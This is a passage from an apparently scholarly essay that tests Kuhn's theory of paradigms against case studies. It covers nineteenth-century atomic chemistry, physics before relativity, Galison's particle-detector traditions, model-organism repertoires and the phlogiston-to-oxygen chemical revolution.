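Chang argues that better ways of counting atoms, which came from substitution reactions in organic chemistry, mattered more than Stanislao Cannizzaro's revival of Avogadro's neglected hypothesis around 1860. In the usual account, chemists saw that the hypothesis was right once Cannizzaro revived it. For an example of the substitution work, Alexander Williamson assigned water, alcohol and ether to the same type, with two replaceable places. Water has hydrogen in both, alcohol has hydrogen in one and an ethyl group in the other, and ether has ethyl groups in both. On his model, sulphuric acid helps turn alcohol into ether through two exchanges of hydrogen and ethyl. Since nobody can replace half an atom, a chemist who can replace a molecule's hydrogen in two separate steps has reason to think that it contains at least two hydrogen atoms.

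The type chemists' main aim was classification, but their reactions supplied evidence that years of weighing had not. This is Chang's best evidence that the systems helped one another. It doesn't show that chemistry advanced faster than it would have with a single system, because nobody can observe how that would have gone. But it makes it hard to argue that a mature science needs unanimity to make progress on a fundamental question.

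The agreement was also limited. Many leading chemists who accepted the new formulas still doubted that atoms were real. August Kekulé, who proposed the ring structure of benzene, thought their existence was a question for metaphysics. The new structural chemistry also didn't explain what makes atoms combine and separate. Physical chemists took up that problem, but a full answer came only with quantum mechanics. Chang therefore describes the consensus as a rearrangement of the field that began another period with several approaches.

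Schummer (2013), reviewing Chang's book in the journal *Hyle*, thinks that the clear-cut separation of the chemists into five systems is exaggerated, and points out that Chang himself calls the systems "contemporary fictions". Some of Chang's own details support the objection. William Wollaston used the HO set of weights but also attempted three-dimensional models of molecules, and Thomas Thomson, who also used that set, was still publishing figures for atomic volumes in 1831. Schummer still accepts Chang's main point, that chemists reached a successful account of atoms through fruitful competition. For the argument against Kuhn, the exact number of systems matters less than the fact that individual chemists worked across them, which makes it difficult to treat the systems as separate scientific communities.

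A dispute over electrolysis, the splitting of compounds by an electric current, lasted even longer. When a battery decomposes water, hydrogen appears at one electrode and oxygen at the other. If the current breaks up single molecules, it is hard to explain why the two gases appear so far apart. Some researchers suggested that one of them travels invisibly through the water. Theodor Grotthuss proposed a chain of molecules between the electrodes, each exchanging atoms with the next. No explanation convinced the field until Svante Arrhenius proposed his theory of ions, almost a century after the first experiments. Kuhn could reasonably call this an unsolved puzzle within a paradigm, because most of the researchers agreed on what water is made of and how to do the experiment. The atomic chemists disagreed more deeply, since they also differed over what chemistry should try to find out.

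### Physics before relativity

Kuhn drew most of his examples from physics. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend, his colleague at Berkeley, read a draft of the book and objected, in several long letters in 1961 and 1962, that what Kuhn presented as one paradigm, classical physics, was really "a bundle of alternatives". Some physicists thought that bodies act on each other only by contact, others that they act at a distance. Some theories described reversible processes and others described irreversible ones. Chang (2024) goes through the letters in detail in *Feyerabend and Kuhn on Monism and Pluralism*.

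In a 1970 paper, Feyerabend counted at least three incompatible paradigms in mid-nineteenth-century physics: mechanics, thermodynamics and electrodynamics. Around 1900, physicists were still arguing about which should be the foundation for the others. Some hoped to explain everything mechanically, Wilhelm Wien wanted to derive mechanics from electromagnetism, and Wilhelm Ostwald wanted to base physics on energy and do without atoms.

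Feyerabend thought that such rivalry can reveal problems that research under a single paradigm cannot. His example was Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid. He argued that physicists who used only the thermodynamics of heat and work would not have discovered that this motion was a problem for their theory. They needed the kinetic theory, which explains heat by the motion of molecules and gave them predictions to test. Chang notes that the historical details are open to dispute but finds the general point plausible. Special relativity is the clearer case, because it came out of a conflict between Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's electrodynamics. Imre Lakatos, another critic of Kuhn, went further and argued that scientists only ever test research programmes against their rivals, by comparing how well each produces and copes with new observations.

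Chang also gives a weaker example, the long competition between the particle and wave theories of light, in which he says neither side ever fully dominated. Kuhn read the same history as a succession of paradigms, from particles in the eighteenth century to waves in the nineteenth and photons in the twentieth. The survival of a minority view refutes him only if the minority was doing productive research of its own.

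### Partial paradigms and the case for several systems

If several frameworks can coexist in a mature field, Kuhn's vocabulary needs some adjustment. In *Beyond Kuhn*, Darrell Rowbottom keeps Kuhn's disciplinary matrix but allows for partial matrices, which lack some of the usual elements or have less of them. A group might share values, methods and metaphysical beliefs but no theory, or it might have very few exemplars that everyone accepts. Partial matrices can also overlap, so that two groups share some elements and differ on the rest.

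Rowbottom illustrates the idea with springs. Suppose that two physicists both accept F = −kx, where F is the force a spring exerts, x is how far it is stretched and k is a constant. One correctly thinks that k differs from spring to spring, while the other thinks it is the same for all springs. They hold different theories but would solve many problems in the same way, so they could share much of their training and technique. Similarly, the chemists who disagreed about water all used the balance and accepted the laws of combining weights, but they differed over formulas and aims.

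Rowbottom is mainly interested in how science ought to work. His view, which he calls methodological contextualism, is that science needs people to solve puzzles, criticize and invent new ideas, and that the right balance depends on the state of the field and on who is available. A stubborn scientist may get results from a theory that others have given up on, while an easily bored one may be better at spotting anomalies. A field can put more effort into new ideas when its puzzles prove difficult, without waiting for a crisis that affects everyone. It may do best with two contradictory theories if each solves problems that the other can't.

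He also attacks Kuhn's claim that research under a paradigm reaches a precision that scientists couldn't achieve any other way. He imagines scientists whose captors force them to work within a framework they consider worthless. They could still solve its puzzles, so commitment can't be necessary. The example is far-fetched, but it only has to show that Kuhn's claim is too strong. A more ordinary example is a small group of dissidents who develop a rival approach when there is no crisis. They might work more precisely than the majority because they know nobody will take them seriously otherwise. Kuhn could retreat to the much more plausible claim that commitment usually helps, but that gives no reason for everyone in a field to be committed to the same thing.

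Chang bases his pluralism instead on a doubt that people will ever find one perfect theory that meets all their needs. He concludes that they should keep several systems of practice going. He separates two kinds of benefit. The benefits of toleration come from letting each system do what it does well, even if its members ignore everyone else. The benefits of interaction come when systems compete, borrow from one another or combine. Toleration would have been enough for analysts and type chemists to pursue their separate aims, but agreement on H2O required interaction.

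Chang thinks scientists should still judge which systems are worth pursuing, so he is not claiming that every view is as good as any other. But he wants them to actively develop neglected alternatives, not just permit them. He accepts that money and researchers are limited, and replies that democracies already make imperfect but reasonable decisions among competing interests. His answer leaves open how many systems a funder should support and when to give up on one. We can't get a number from the history either, because the alternatives that survive in the record are mostly those that somebody thought worth developing.

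### Kuhn's small communities

Kuhn never thought that a paradigm had to cover a whole science. In the book, he told a story about a distinguished physicist and a distinguished chemist who were asked whether a single atom of helium is a molecule. The chemist said yes, because the atom behaves like a molecule in the kinetic theory of gases. The physicist said no. Each answered from the training and practice of his own specialty. If paradigms belong to specialties like these, we should expect a large science to contain many of them, and the variety of frameworks in nineteenth-century physics doesn't count against Kuhn's view.

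In the 1969 Postscript, Kuhn asked his readers to imagine an evolutionary tree on which the modern specialties branch off from early natural philosophy and the crafts. A line drawn from the trunk to the tip of one branch, without turning back, passes through a succession of theories related by descent. Many branches can be alive at any time, each with its own succession of theories.

Specialization became central to Kuhn's late work, in which, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he moved from a historical philosophy of science to an evolutionary one. The philosopher Vincenzo Politi observes that specialization seems less destructive than a revolution, since a new specialty can appear without an existing one disappearing. He argues that it still fits Kuhn's model because the scientists who move into the new specialty undergo a revolutionary change. He uses the discovery of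 the structure of DNA to answer critics who think Kuhn cannot account for a revolution that overthrows nothing.

Lydia Patton defends a similarly local reading in a chapter of Mizrahi's *The Kuhnian Image of Science* (2018). In her view, Kuhn was mainly explaining how scientists learn to do research. She also finds an unstated premise in Kuhn's book, that no single paradigm gives access to all phenomena. She thinks Kuhn gave insufficient evidence for this, although he could reply that no paradigm has ever done so. If she is right, Kuhn's theory requires more than one paradigm across science, rather than just allowing for it.

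This reply works well for helium and for much of physics. Feyerabend had anticipated it and objected that the branches of physics could not have been independent, because their interaction overthrew the classical theories. But separate specialties can affect one another, as Kuhn accepted in 1969.

The reply can also make the claim true by definition. If historians count two communities wherever they find two frameworks, no community will have more than one. Historians can avoid this and leave the claim open to refutation by following Kuhn's 1969 advice to identify the community first, from its members' contacts with one another.

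Atomic chemistry seems more like one community with several frameworks than five specialties that shared a subject. Chemists who preferred different formulas were arguing about the same substances, and some of them, such as Wollaston, worked in more than one framework. The agreement on H2O also depended on evidence passing between frameworks. A full test would need a careful study of who wrote to and cited whom.

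A defender of Kuhn can still say that the chemists shared one disciplinary matrix and disagreed only about some of the models in it, which is how Kuhn treated their dispute over the existence of atoms. This defence has some merit, because the chemists had all inherited Lavoisier's list of elements and a common practice of analysis. But as Rowbottom points out, Kuhn never explains how to tell two versions of one matrix from two different matrices. And if one matrix can contain rival formulas, rival explanations of chemical bonding and different aims for the whole field, it no longer provides the agreement on fundamentals that was supposed to make normal science productive.

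Defenders can make the same argument more successfully about some present-day sciences. Nuclear physicists use several models of the atomic nucleus, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021), and climate scientists use different simulations for different tasks, such as predicting global averages or regional change. Philosophers often compare such models to maps of the same place made for different purposes. Scientists who choose between models this way need not disagree about fundamentals, so we can't tell how many paradigms a field has by counting its models.

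Chang questions why Kuhn thought a paradigm needed a monopoly on its field. A group can train its students in one way, take its foundations for granted and pursue its puzzles in great detail while another group in the field does something else. It needs money and protection from interference to do this, but not control of the field. Kuhn feared that scientists without a common paradigm would waste their time arguing about first principles, as some early researchers on electricity had. The atomic chemists mostly avoided this because each group had enough work that did not depend on winning the argument.

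## Whether the parts of a paradigm change together

Even if a field has several frameworks, Kuhn could still be right that each one is a package of theory, methods and standards that scientists take up or give up as a whole. Two groups that disagree about theory but share methods and standards can use these to settle the dispute. If all three change at once, the groups have much less to appeal to, and Kuhn's comparison with a sudden switch between seeing a duck and seeing a rabbit in the same drawing becomes more plausible.

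### Laudan's net

In *Science and Values* (1984), the philosopher Larry Laudan argued against the idea that the parts of a paradigm change together. He began with an older view, on which scientists settle disagreements about theories by appealing to shared methods, such as rules for testing, and disagreements about methods by appealing to shared aims. If they disagree about aims, they have nothing further to appeal to, and the choice starts to look like a matter of taste. Laudan thought that scientists agree less than this view requires, because shared aims seldom single out one method and shared methods seldom single out one theory.

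He replaced the ladder with a net, which he called the reticulated model. In it, theories, methods and aims are all on one level, and any of them can give scientists a reason to revise the others. Medical trials show how a discovery can change a method. Researchers found that patients often improve because they expect to, so they began giving some patients dummy pills, without telling any patient whether their pill was real. The aim of finding out whether a drug works stayed the same.

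Scientists can also criticize an aim for being utopian, meaning that nobody could reach it, or for conflicting with the values implicit in the work they already accept. For example, a community that claims to want only certain knowledge but admires theories that could never be certain has a reason to reconsider its aim.

One of Laudan's examples is the method of hypothesis, in which a scientist guesses at a hidden cause, works out its consequences, and checks whether they occur. The method was popular in the seventeenth century, when many natural philosophers explained the world by tiny invisible corpuscles. It fell out of favour in the first half of the eighteenth century as Newton's ideas spread, because many of his followers thought scientists should draw laws from observation and leave unobservable causes alone.

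Some researchers proposed such causes anyway. David Hartley explained sensation by vibrations of minute particles in the nerves, and Georges-Louis Le Sage explained gravity by invisible particles that strike bodies from every side. Neither could present his theory as a summary of observations. Rather than give up their theories, they argued that the accepted method was too narrow and defended the method of hypothesis, which revived in the second half of the century. Here the theories changed first and gave people a reason to change the method.

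The aim changed much later. According to Martinez (2018), in *Analysis of the Prevailing Views Regarding the Nature of Theory-Change*, Laudan held that the aim shifted from infallible knowledge to highly probable knowledge in the late nineteenth century. The delay is a little surprising, because a false guess can have true consequences, so the method of hypothesis always leaves some doubt.

In Laudan's general scheme, a field's theory (T), methods (M) and aims (A) can change at different times. The field might go from (T1, M1, A1) to (T2, M1, A1), and then to (T2, M2, A2). At each step, scientists keep at least one part that they can use to judge the change. But a historian who compares only the first and last states will find that all three parts have changed, and may conclude that they changed together. Laudan thought that many apparent revolutions were sequences of this kind, viewed in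 too little detail to show the steps.

Martinez, in an undergraduate essay, objects that past piecemeal changes cannot guarantee that a future change will be piecemeal. This is true, but it does little to weaken the case against Kuhn, because Kuhn's claim is also about how science has usually gone, and even one good example shows that the parts can change separately. His better objection is that scientists value many things besides certainty, and some of those values may have changed along with theories and methods. Patrick Suppes, in his *Review of Larry Laudan, Science and Values*, praises Laudan's criticisms of Kuhn but observes that he offers only one-line examples of scientific values, such as truth, coherence and simplicity. It is hard to tell when a field's aims changed without a fuller description of them.

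Kuhn gave a good example of a theory that changed a standard. By the middle of the eighteenth century, most physicists had stopped expecting Newton's theory to explain why bodies attract one another, and accepted attraction as a basic property of matter. But by Kuhn's account they did this gradually, after finding that they could neither do without Newton's theory nor make it meet the old standard. Although the theory and the standard were plainly connected, they changed decades apart.

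In his later writings, Kuhn also allows that some parts of a paradigm can change without the others. Ernan McMullin, in *Rationality and Paradigm Change in Science*, points out that Kuhn never took "incommensurable" to mean "incomparable", and argues that shared values let scientists compare theories that have no common measure. If both sides of a revolution value accuracy and consistency, at least one part of the old paradigm has survived, although the two sides may apply those values differently.

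### Three strands of physics

Laudan's evidence came mostly from what scientists believed and how they defended it. The historian of physics Peter Galison also looked at their equipment. His *History, Philosophy, and the Central Metaphor* (1988) argued that philosophers had given historians two bad ways of dividing up the past. The logical positivists of the 1920s and 1930s, who wanted to base all knowledge on experience, pictured a continuous record of observations, with the theories built on it coming and going. Kuhn and other critics reversed the order, putting theory first and holding that a break in theory also causes a break in observation.

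Galison proposed that physics has three parts (theory, experiment and instruments), each with its own breaks. He called their periods "intercalated", meaning that they overlap like bricks in a wall. Staggered joints make a wall harder to split, and physicists likewise get through a break in one part by relying on the other two. Galison left historians to find out whether the breaks coincide in a given case, and he did not think that any one part always leads. Experimenters led the early work on high-temperature superconductors, for instance, while string theorists in the same decade worked closely with mathematicians and had no clear prospect of an experiment.

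The arrival of quantum mechanics in 1926–27 is a hard test for this view, because few changes in physical theory have been so drastic. Yet Galison notes in *Trading Zone* that experimenters went on measuring spectra, specific heats and the radiation from hot bodies, and kept talking to theorists throughout. He thinks we should expect this, because experimenters want to study a new and doubtful theory with the instruments they trust most. With unproven apparatus, they could not tell whether a strange result was due to the theory or the machine.

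An earlier dispute, over the mass of the electron, shows how this continuity helps. Max Abraham and Hendrik Lorentz both thought an electron's mass came entirely from its interaction with its own electromagnetic field. Abraham took the electron to be a rigid sphere, while Lorentz held that it flattens as it moves. Albert Einstein derived his predictions from an analysis of space and time, without a theory of what electrons are made of. The three men therefore meant rather different things by "mass". Kuhn had claimed physicists could measure Newton's mass and Einstein's in the same way only at low speeds.

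Experimenters led by Kaufmann and Bucherer had spent years measuring the mass of very fast electrons with electric and magnetic fields to choose between the theories. The theorists took the results seriously. Lorentz wrote that Kaufmann's figures contradicted his hypothesis and that he had to abandon it. Einstein doubted that Kaufmann had done the experiment properly, but he worked out predictions for it, analysed the data in detail, and designed his own version. Galison points out that nobody in the dispute behaved as though there were a separate experiment for each meaning of "mass".

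### Pictures and counts

In *Image and Logic* (1997), Galison applied this approach to particle detectors and found that physicists had built them in two competing traditions.

In *Abbild und Logik*, a German text from the book, Galison writes that physicists in the image tradition wanted images so clear that a single one could be evidence for a new entity or effect. In a cloud chamber, a charged particle passing through moist air leaves a trail of droplets, which a camera can record. Later physicists used nuclear emulsions, thick photographic layers in which a particle leaves a visible track, and bubble chambers, in which it leaves a string of bubbles in a liquid heated past its boiling point.

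Physicists in the logic tradition preferred to count events. A Geiger–Müller counter gives an electrical pulse when a charged particle passes through it, but no picture of the particle's path. These physicists later developed spark chambers and wire chambers from such counters. They based their arguments on statistics from a great many events, and knew less about each one than an image physicist, who might study only a handful in detail.

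Charles Wilson developed the cloud chamber while trying to imitate the weather in his laboratory, drawing on photography and the instruments of meteorology rather than on a theory of particles. The device came into use around the turn of the twentieth century and was still a standard tool after quantum mechanics had replaced the older theory of the atom. The history of instruments therefore has its own chronology, which a historian who looked only at theories would miss.

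The traditions do give Kuhn some support. In *What can particle physicists count on?* (1999), a symposium on the book, Galison explains that he grouped the instruments by the training that teachers handed down, by shared techniques, and by what physicists accepted as a demonstration. These went together for decades, and were tied to particular instruments and ways of working. When Luis Alvarez organised work on his bubble chamber like a factory, logic physicists rejected the arrangement because they thought experimenters should build, run and analyse their own experiments, and be able to manipulate the apparatus while it was working.

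But this package did not include a theory of matter, since users of bubble chambers and spark chambers could study the same particles. David Gooding, reviewing the book in the symposium, writes that the traditions also began to converge by the 1960s. The time projection chamber combined pulse counting with computer analysis to make three-dimensional images of large numbers of events. Physicists got the detail of one tradition and the statistics of the other without having to convert from one tradition to the other.

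A defender of Kuhn can reply that Galison's strands are really separate communities. Theorists, experimenters and instrument builders each have their own journals and conferences and mostly exchange drafts among themselves, and Kuhn proposed to identify communities by these signs. Each community might then have its own paradigm, which changes as a whole but at a different time from the others. Galison recognised that if the strands were this separate, continuity in one could not help physicists through a break in another, and he compared the result to "decaying plywood". His solution was the trading zone, a setting in which groups with different frameworks cooperate through a limited shared language. The reply also conflicts with Kuhn's own conception of a paradigm. He meant a paradigm to join theory to instruments and methods, and it can't do that if theorists and the people who use the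 instruments have different paradigms.

### How much coincidence Kuhn's claim requires

An invented example helps show how strong the package claim is. Suppose that a field has three strands (theory, methods and standards), and that each has a 0.2 probability of breaking in any given decade, independently of the others. At least one strand would break in nearly half of all decades (1 − 0.8³ = 0.488), but all three would break in only one decade out of 125 (0.2³ = 0.008).

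Kuhn's claim therefore requires the strands to depend strongly on one another. To see how strongly, suppose that in a decade when theory breaks, methods and standards each break with probability 0.8, independently of each other, and that in a decade when theory holds, each breaks with probability 0.05. Each strand still breaks in a fifth of decades on average, but the breaks now tend to fall in the same decades.

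| In any one decade (invented figures) | Independent strands | Strongly linked strands |
|---|---|---|
| At least one strand breaks | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| All three strands break | 0.008 | 0.128 |
| Share of decades with a break in which all three break | under 2% | 46% |

Even with links this strong, most decades that have a break have only a partial one. The links would have to be even stronger for wholesale replacement to be the normal pattern.

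The length of the period also matters. If the strands are independent and we look at fifty years instead of ten, each has a probability of 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67, of breaking at least once. The probability that all three break in that time is about 0.30. This illustrates Laudan's point about distance, since a historian who treats half a century as one revolution could easily find that theory, methods and standards all changed in it, even if they changed independently.

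To test Kuhn's claim that the parts of a paradigm change together, historians would need to date changes in theory, methods and standards separately. They would need to decide in advance what counts as a break in a method or a standard, and ideally the person dating the methods would not know when the theory changed. They would also need to include quiet periods and minor episodes, since famous revolutions are famous partly because so much changed in them. If breaks still clustered within a few years and seldom happened alone, that would be good evidence for Kuhn's claim.

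Several parts of a paradigm can change at about the same time for the same outside reason, so clustering alone would not show that one change led to another. Galison's *Practice All the Way Down* describes how American physicists came out of wartime work on radar and nuclear weapons with new instruments, new methods of calculation and experience of working in large teams with industry. These changes came close together because of the war. To show that a new theory had led to a new method, a historian would need letters, notebooks or papers in which scientists gave the theory as their reason for changing the method.

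Laudan's and Galison's cases do not show how often the parts of a paradigm change together, because both men were looking for episodes in which the parts changed separately. The cases refute the claim that scientists can only replace a paradigm as a whole, but they leave open the weaker claim that changes in one part often lead to changes in the others.

### Repertoires

If theory, methods and standards can change separately, we need another explanation for why they so often stay together. The philosophers Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli offer one in *Repertoires* (2016), based on how scientists organise their work. They define a repertoire as a well-aligned set of skills, behaviours, and material, social and intellectual components that a group can use to do a certain kind of science. They took the word from the performing arts. A jazz musician's repertoire includes songs and the knowledge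 of what to do with them, and no two performances are quite alike.

Their main example is research on model organisms, the few species that biologists study intensively in the hope of learning about many others. These include the fruit fly, the zebrafish, baker's yeast, the worm *C. elegans* and the small weed *Arabidopsis*. Most were cheap and easy to keep, but they were not objectively the best material for research. They became dominant because their supporters convinced colleagues and governments that biologists would gain by working on the same species.

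The repertoire that grew up around them had several parts. Researchers shared the idea of a model system and broadly agreed on which questions to pursue. They obtained public money for open-ended research, agreed to share data and techniques before publication, set up stock centres that supplied standard specimens, and built databases for their results. Ankeny and Leonelli argue that these parts could not have worked well alone. For instance, scientists would not have gone on sharing so freely without public funding to distribute specimens and data.

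The features of the *Arabidopsis* research community formed something much like a package, but people had to assemble and maintain it. The biologists Chris and Shauna Somerville planned the community from the start, borrowing many of its features from *C. elegans* researchers, and the plan took two generations of researchers to realise. Other groups could then copy the arrangement, much as a new franchise branch adopts an existing business model.

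Mouse researchers tried to adopt the same repertoire and failed. They had the idea of a model organism and the sequencing technology, but much of their work took place in private facilities, under strict regulation and intellectual property rules. They could not establish the free, shared stock centres and databases that other communities had, and mouse strains remained expensive to access. Mouse research still flourished, and far more scientists work on mice than on any of the other species. Some of them complain that poor coordination makes it hard to compare results or tackle broader questions. This suggests that a field can be productive even when its parts don't all fit together, but that the poor fit affects which questions it can answer.

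Repertoires also differ from Kuhn's paradigms in that a community can use several at once, several communities can use the same one, and no single component holds the rest together. Repertoires include money and institutions, which Kuhn's exemplars do not, so they can reveal conflicts that a list of theories and methods would miss. When some researchers on model organisms moved into synthetic biology, which draws on private partners, they no longer knew whether they were allowed to publish their data immediately. The reason to abandon early sharing came from their new source of funding rather than from their theories or techniques.

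The parts of a repertoire also change at different times. In the 1970s, researchers on model organisms concentrated on building stock centres. In the 1980s and 1990s, once they could rely on standard specimens, they turned to sharing data and sequencing genes. More recently, many have begun to study how the same species vary in the wild. In *Repertoires and the Problem of Piecemeal Change*, Dietrich and Crowe (2018) conclude that we should rarely expect a repertoire to change, or stay the same, as a whole.

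Sample (2016), in *Silent Performances*, argues that Ankeny and Leonelli still look at science too much from the inside and leave some of its social elements out of their framework. If he is right, a full description would need even more parts. By the arithmetic above, each extra part makes it less likely that all the parts change together, unless they are very tightly linked.

### What training holds together

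Kuhn's defenders answer that exemplars link the parts of a paradigm. On their account, scientists learn theory, method and standards together from exemplars, so they don't hold them as separate items that they could exchange one by one.

Kuhn's education shows why he might have thought that the parts of a paradigm change together. He wrote his doctoral thesis at Harvard under John Van Vleck, calculating properties of simple metals, such as how strongly their atoms hold together. According to Galison, he extended a method that Eugene Wigner and Frederick Seitz had published in 1933–34, and relied on standard textbooks, including one by Van Vleck. For one of the energies he needed for lithium, Seitz had found 0.700 and Kuhn got 0.706. Such work requires knowing quantum mechanics, which approximations to make, and how close an answer has to be. Students learn all three from the same worked calculations,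 so if a field adopts new calculations, its next generation will learn a new theory, new methods and new standards together.

Galison's history of detectors supports this account of training. He traces the image tradition through a line of teachers and students, from Robert Millikan to Carl Anderson to Donald Glaser, who passed on how to photograph tracks, how to analyse them and how much a picture could prove. But people can later separate what they learned together. When Glaser invented the bubble chamber, he replaced the moist air of the cloud chamber with a liquid, and the physicists who used his device kept the photography, the analysis of tracks and the trust in pictures. The spectroscopists of 1926 also kept using the techniques they had learned under the old theory to study problems posed by the new one.

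A holist could reply that the parts of a paradigm change together over a longer timescale. Working scientists may change one part at a time, but teachers eventually make the parts consistent again, so each new generation learns them as a package. This seems right, and it is compatible with everything Laudan and Galison found. It also means that textbooks are poor evidence for sudden, wholesale change. Kuhn argued that textbook writers hide revolutions by rewriting the past to lead up to the present, and they can hide staggered changes in the same way. A physics student today may read, in the same chapter, about spectral lines that experimenters measured in the nineteenth century and the quantum theory of the 1920s that explains them.

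## The chemical revolution, part by part

Kuhn used the chemical revolution as one of his main examples of a large scientific revolution. Between the 1770s and about 1800, Antoine Lavoisier's theory of oxygen largely displaced an older theory that explained fire by a substance called phlogiston. If theory, methods and standards change together in large revolutions, they should have done so in this one.

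### Burning, metals and acids before Lavoisier

The German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl (1659–1734) held that anything that can burn contains phlogiston and gives it off when it burns. He thought metals contain it too. Heating a metal in air usually turns it into a dull powder, which chemists then called a calx and now call an oxide. Stahl explained this as a loss of phlogiston, so he considered a metal to be a compound of its calx and phlogiston. Heating the calx with charcoal brings the metal back. Stahl thought this happened because charcoal was nearly all phlogiston and supplied what the calx had lost. A fire in a closed space soon goes out, and he thought this was because the air can take up only a limited amount of phlogiston.

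*The development of problems within the phlogiston theories, 1766–1791* (Blumenthal and Ladyman, 2017) describes the most celebrated evidence for phlogiston theory. Stahl mixed sulphuric acid, then called vitriolic acid, with powdered charcoal and obtained sulphur. The acid does not burn but sulphur burns easily, so he concluded that the charcoal had passed its phlogiston to the acid and that sulphur was a compound of the two. In modern terms, the charcoal removed oxygen from the acid. Stahl's conclusion was reasonable given what he knew, though it assumed that the ability to burn comes from a particular substance.

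His theory of acids was less orderly. He thought vitriolic acid was the universal acid, from which the others derive. He took nitric acid, for example, to be vitriolic acid combined with phlogiston, but he gave sulphur the same composition.

A known difficulty for the theory was that a calx weighs more than the metal it came from, although on Stahl's account the metal has lost phlogiston. Stahl offered several explanations, including that a calx is denser. In 1764 the French writer Chardenon suggested that phlogiston makes bodies lighter, and a critic replied that every astronomer and physicist who believed in universal gravitation would be against him. Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau showed in 1772 that metals generally gain weight when they become calxes. Leading defenders of phlogiston later conceded that a metal absorbs something from the air, but maintained that it gives off phlogiston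 at the same time.

### What Lavoisier put in its place

In Lavoisier's theory, phlogiston does not exist, and burning bodies and heated metals combine with oxygen from the air. A metal is therefore a simple substance and its calx is a compound, the reverse of Stahl's view. To explain heat and flame, Lavoisier proposed that oxygen gas is a compound of an oxygen "base" and caloric, a weightless fluid of heat. When the base joins the burning body, the caloric escapes. He also believed that oxygen makes acids acidic, which is why its name means "acid-maker".

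Phlogistonists made many of the discoveries Lavoisier relied on. Henry Cavendish studied hydrogen, which he called "inflammable air", and suggested in 1766 that the phlogiston in metals formed it when the metals dissolved in acid. Joseph Priestley obtained oxygen in 1774 by focusing sunlight on the calx of mercury. He named it "dephlogisticated air" because he thought it contained little phlogiston and could therefore absorb a great deal.

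In 1783 Priestley heated a calx of lead in inflammable air with a large burning lens. The calx turned into lead and almost all the gas disappeared, so he concluded that the calx had absorbed the gas and that the gas was phlogiston. But Lavoisier had just heard from Cavendish's assistant that inflammable air and oxygen form water when they explode together. He argued that oxygen had left the calx and combined with the gas to make water, which Priestley had missed because he had worked over a trough of water. When Priestley repeated the experiment over mercury, he found the water.

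Priestley still did not give up phlogiston. He adopted a new version of the theory from Cavendish, in which inflammable air is water with added phlogiston and dephlogisticated air is water that lacks it. In modern shorthand, let W stand for water, φ for phlogiston, and B for what remains of a metal without its phlogiston. Heating a metal in air then becomes:

(B + φ) + (W − φ) → B + W

In Cavendish's theory, the calx is heavier than the metal because it contains water. Burning inflammable air gives (W + φ) + (W − φ) → 2W, which is water. Passing steam over hot metal, one of Lavoisier's most famous experiments, gives (B + φ) + 2W → (B + W) + (W + φ), a calx and inflammable air, as Lavoisier found. Chang, in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, stresses that Cavendish could account for these results as well as Lavoisier could. Cavendish wrote in 1784 that it would be very difficult to decide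 between the two theories by experiment.

### Seven parts of the change

Kuhn wrote that after discovering oxygen Lavoisier "worked in a different world". In Kuhn's account, chemistry was already in crisis by the early 1770s, because chemists could not apply phlogiston consistently to the new gases and kept adjusting the theory. According to Chemistry World's *How an event in chemistry shaped philosophy*, Kuhn saw a change in language, concepts, questions and research goals as well as theory. The table below dates the change in each of seven parts of chemistry.

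| Part | Practice before | Practice after | Whether and when it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of combustion | Burning bodies give off phlogiston | Burning bodies take up oxygen | Changed. Lavoisier published it in 1777 and completed it after 1783, and it won most of its support after 1785 |
| Theory of acids | Vitriolic acid is the universal acid | All acids contain oxygen | Changed from the late 1770s. The new theory failed around 1810 |
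| Caloric | Heat is a "matter of fire", which some identified with phlogiston | Heat is caloric, a weightless fluid | Partly changed. Lavoisier revised an old idea, which physicists gave up in the nineteenth century |
| Weighing as a test | Chemists weigh the ingredients of minerals and metals | Lavoisier also uses weights before and after a reaction to argue for a theory | Extended gradually |
| Concept of a compound | A compound consists of ordinary substances that survive inside it | The same concept, but metals are now simple and calces compound | The concept was in use by 1718. The sorting changed by 1787 |
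| Naming of substances | Mostly traditional names, such as "oil of vitriol" | Names that indicate composition, such as "sulphuric acid" | Changed abruptly in 1787, after earlier attempts at reform |
| Laboratory technique | Chemists collect gases over water or mercury and heat samples with burning lenses | The same techniques, with more precise instruments | Mostly unchanged. The study of gases began in the 1750s |

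Kuhn's claim that the parts of a paradigm change together has some support here. The theories of combustion and acids, the names of substances, and their classification as simple or compound all changed within about ten years, mostly through the work of one group. These changes were also connected. The name "oxide of lead" implies that the substance is lead combined with oxygen, so a chemist could hardly use it without accepting part of the theory. But the concept of a compound was decades old, and the techniques came largely from phlogistonists. The new theories of acids and heat later failed at different times, and the old theory of combustion did not return. This looks more like the staggered change Laudan described than the replacement of everything at once.

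### What stayed the same

The historian Ursula Klein goes further and denies that there was a chemical revolution at all. In *A Revolution that never happened*, Klein (2014) argues that Lavoisier did not change chemists' ideas of what kinds of substance exist, their way of explaining reactions, or their main methods.

Her argument begins with an older change. Chemists in the tradition of Aristotle explained the variety of natural substances by a few elements, whose qualities blended to produce a uniform material. Chemists repeatedly failed to separate such materials into their elements, but metalworkers and apothecaries could make alloys and salts from known ingredients and then recover those ingredients. This work led to the idea that a compound consists of ordinary substances held together by affinity, a tendency to combine that is stronger between some substances than others.

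In 1718 the French chemist and apothecary Étienne François Geoffroy arranged these affinities in a table. Each column listed substances in order of their affinity for the one at its head, so a chemist could see which would displace another from a compound. Geoffroy put phlogiston at the top of the list for vitriolic acid, above the alkalis, earths and metals. Klein infers that phlogiston had become an ingredient like any other. Like the phlogistonists, Lavoisier explained reactions by ingredients that separate and recombine according to their affinities.

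They did disagree about which substances are simple. Lavoisier moved metals, sulphur and phosphorus from the compounds to the simple substances, and moved calces, sulphuric acid and phosphoric acid the other way. Salts and alloys remained compounds, while alkalis and earths remained simple. Klein calls the classification that Lavoisier and his colleagues published in 1787 a mirror image of the old one, because swapping these two groups converts one into the other. She also counts 27 hypothetical entries among Lavoisier's simple substances, including caloric and the unseen "radicals" of many acids, compared with only two hypothetical substances for the phlogistonists. This is hard to reconcile with the familiar story that Lavoisier replaced speculation with observation.

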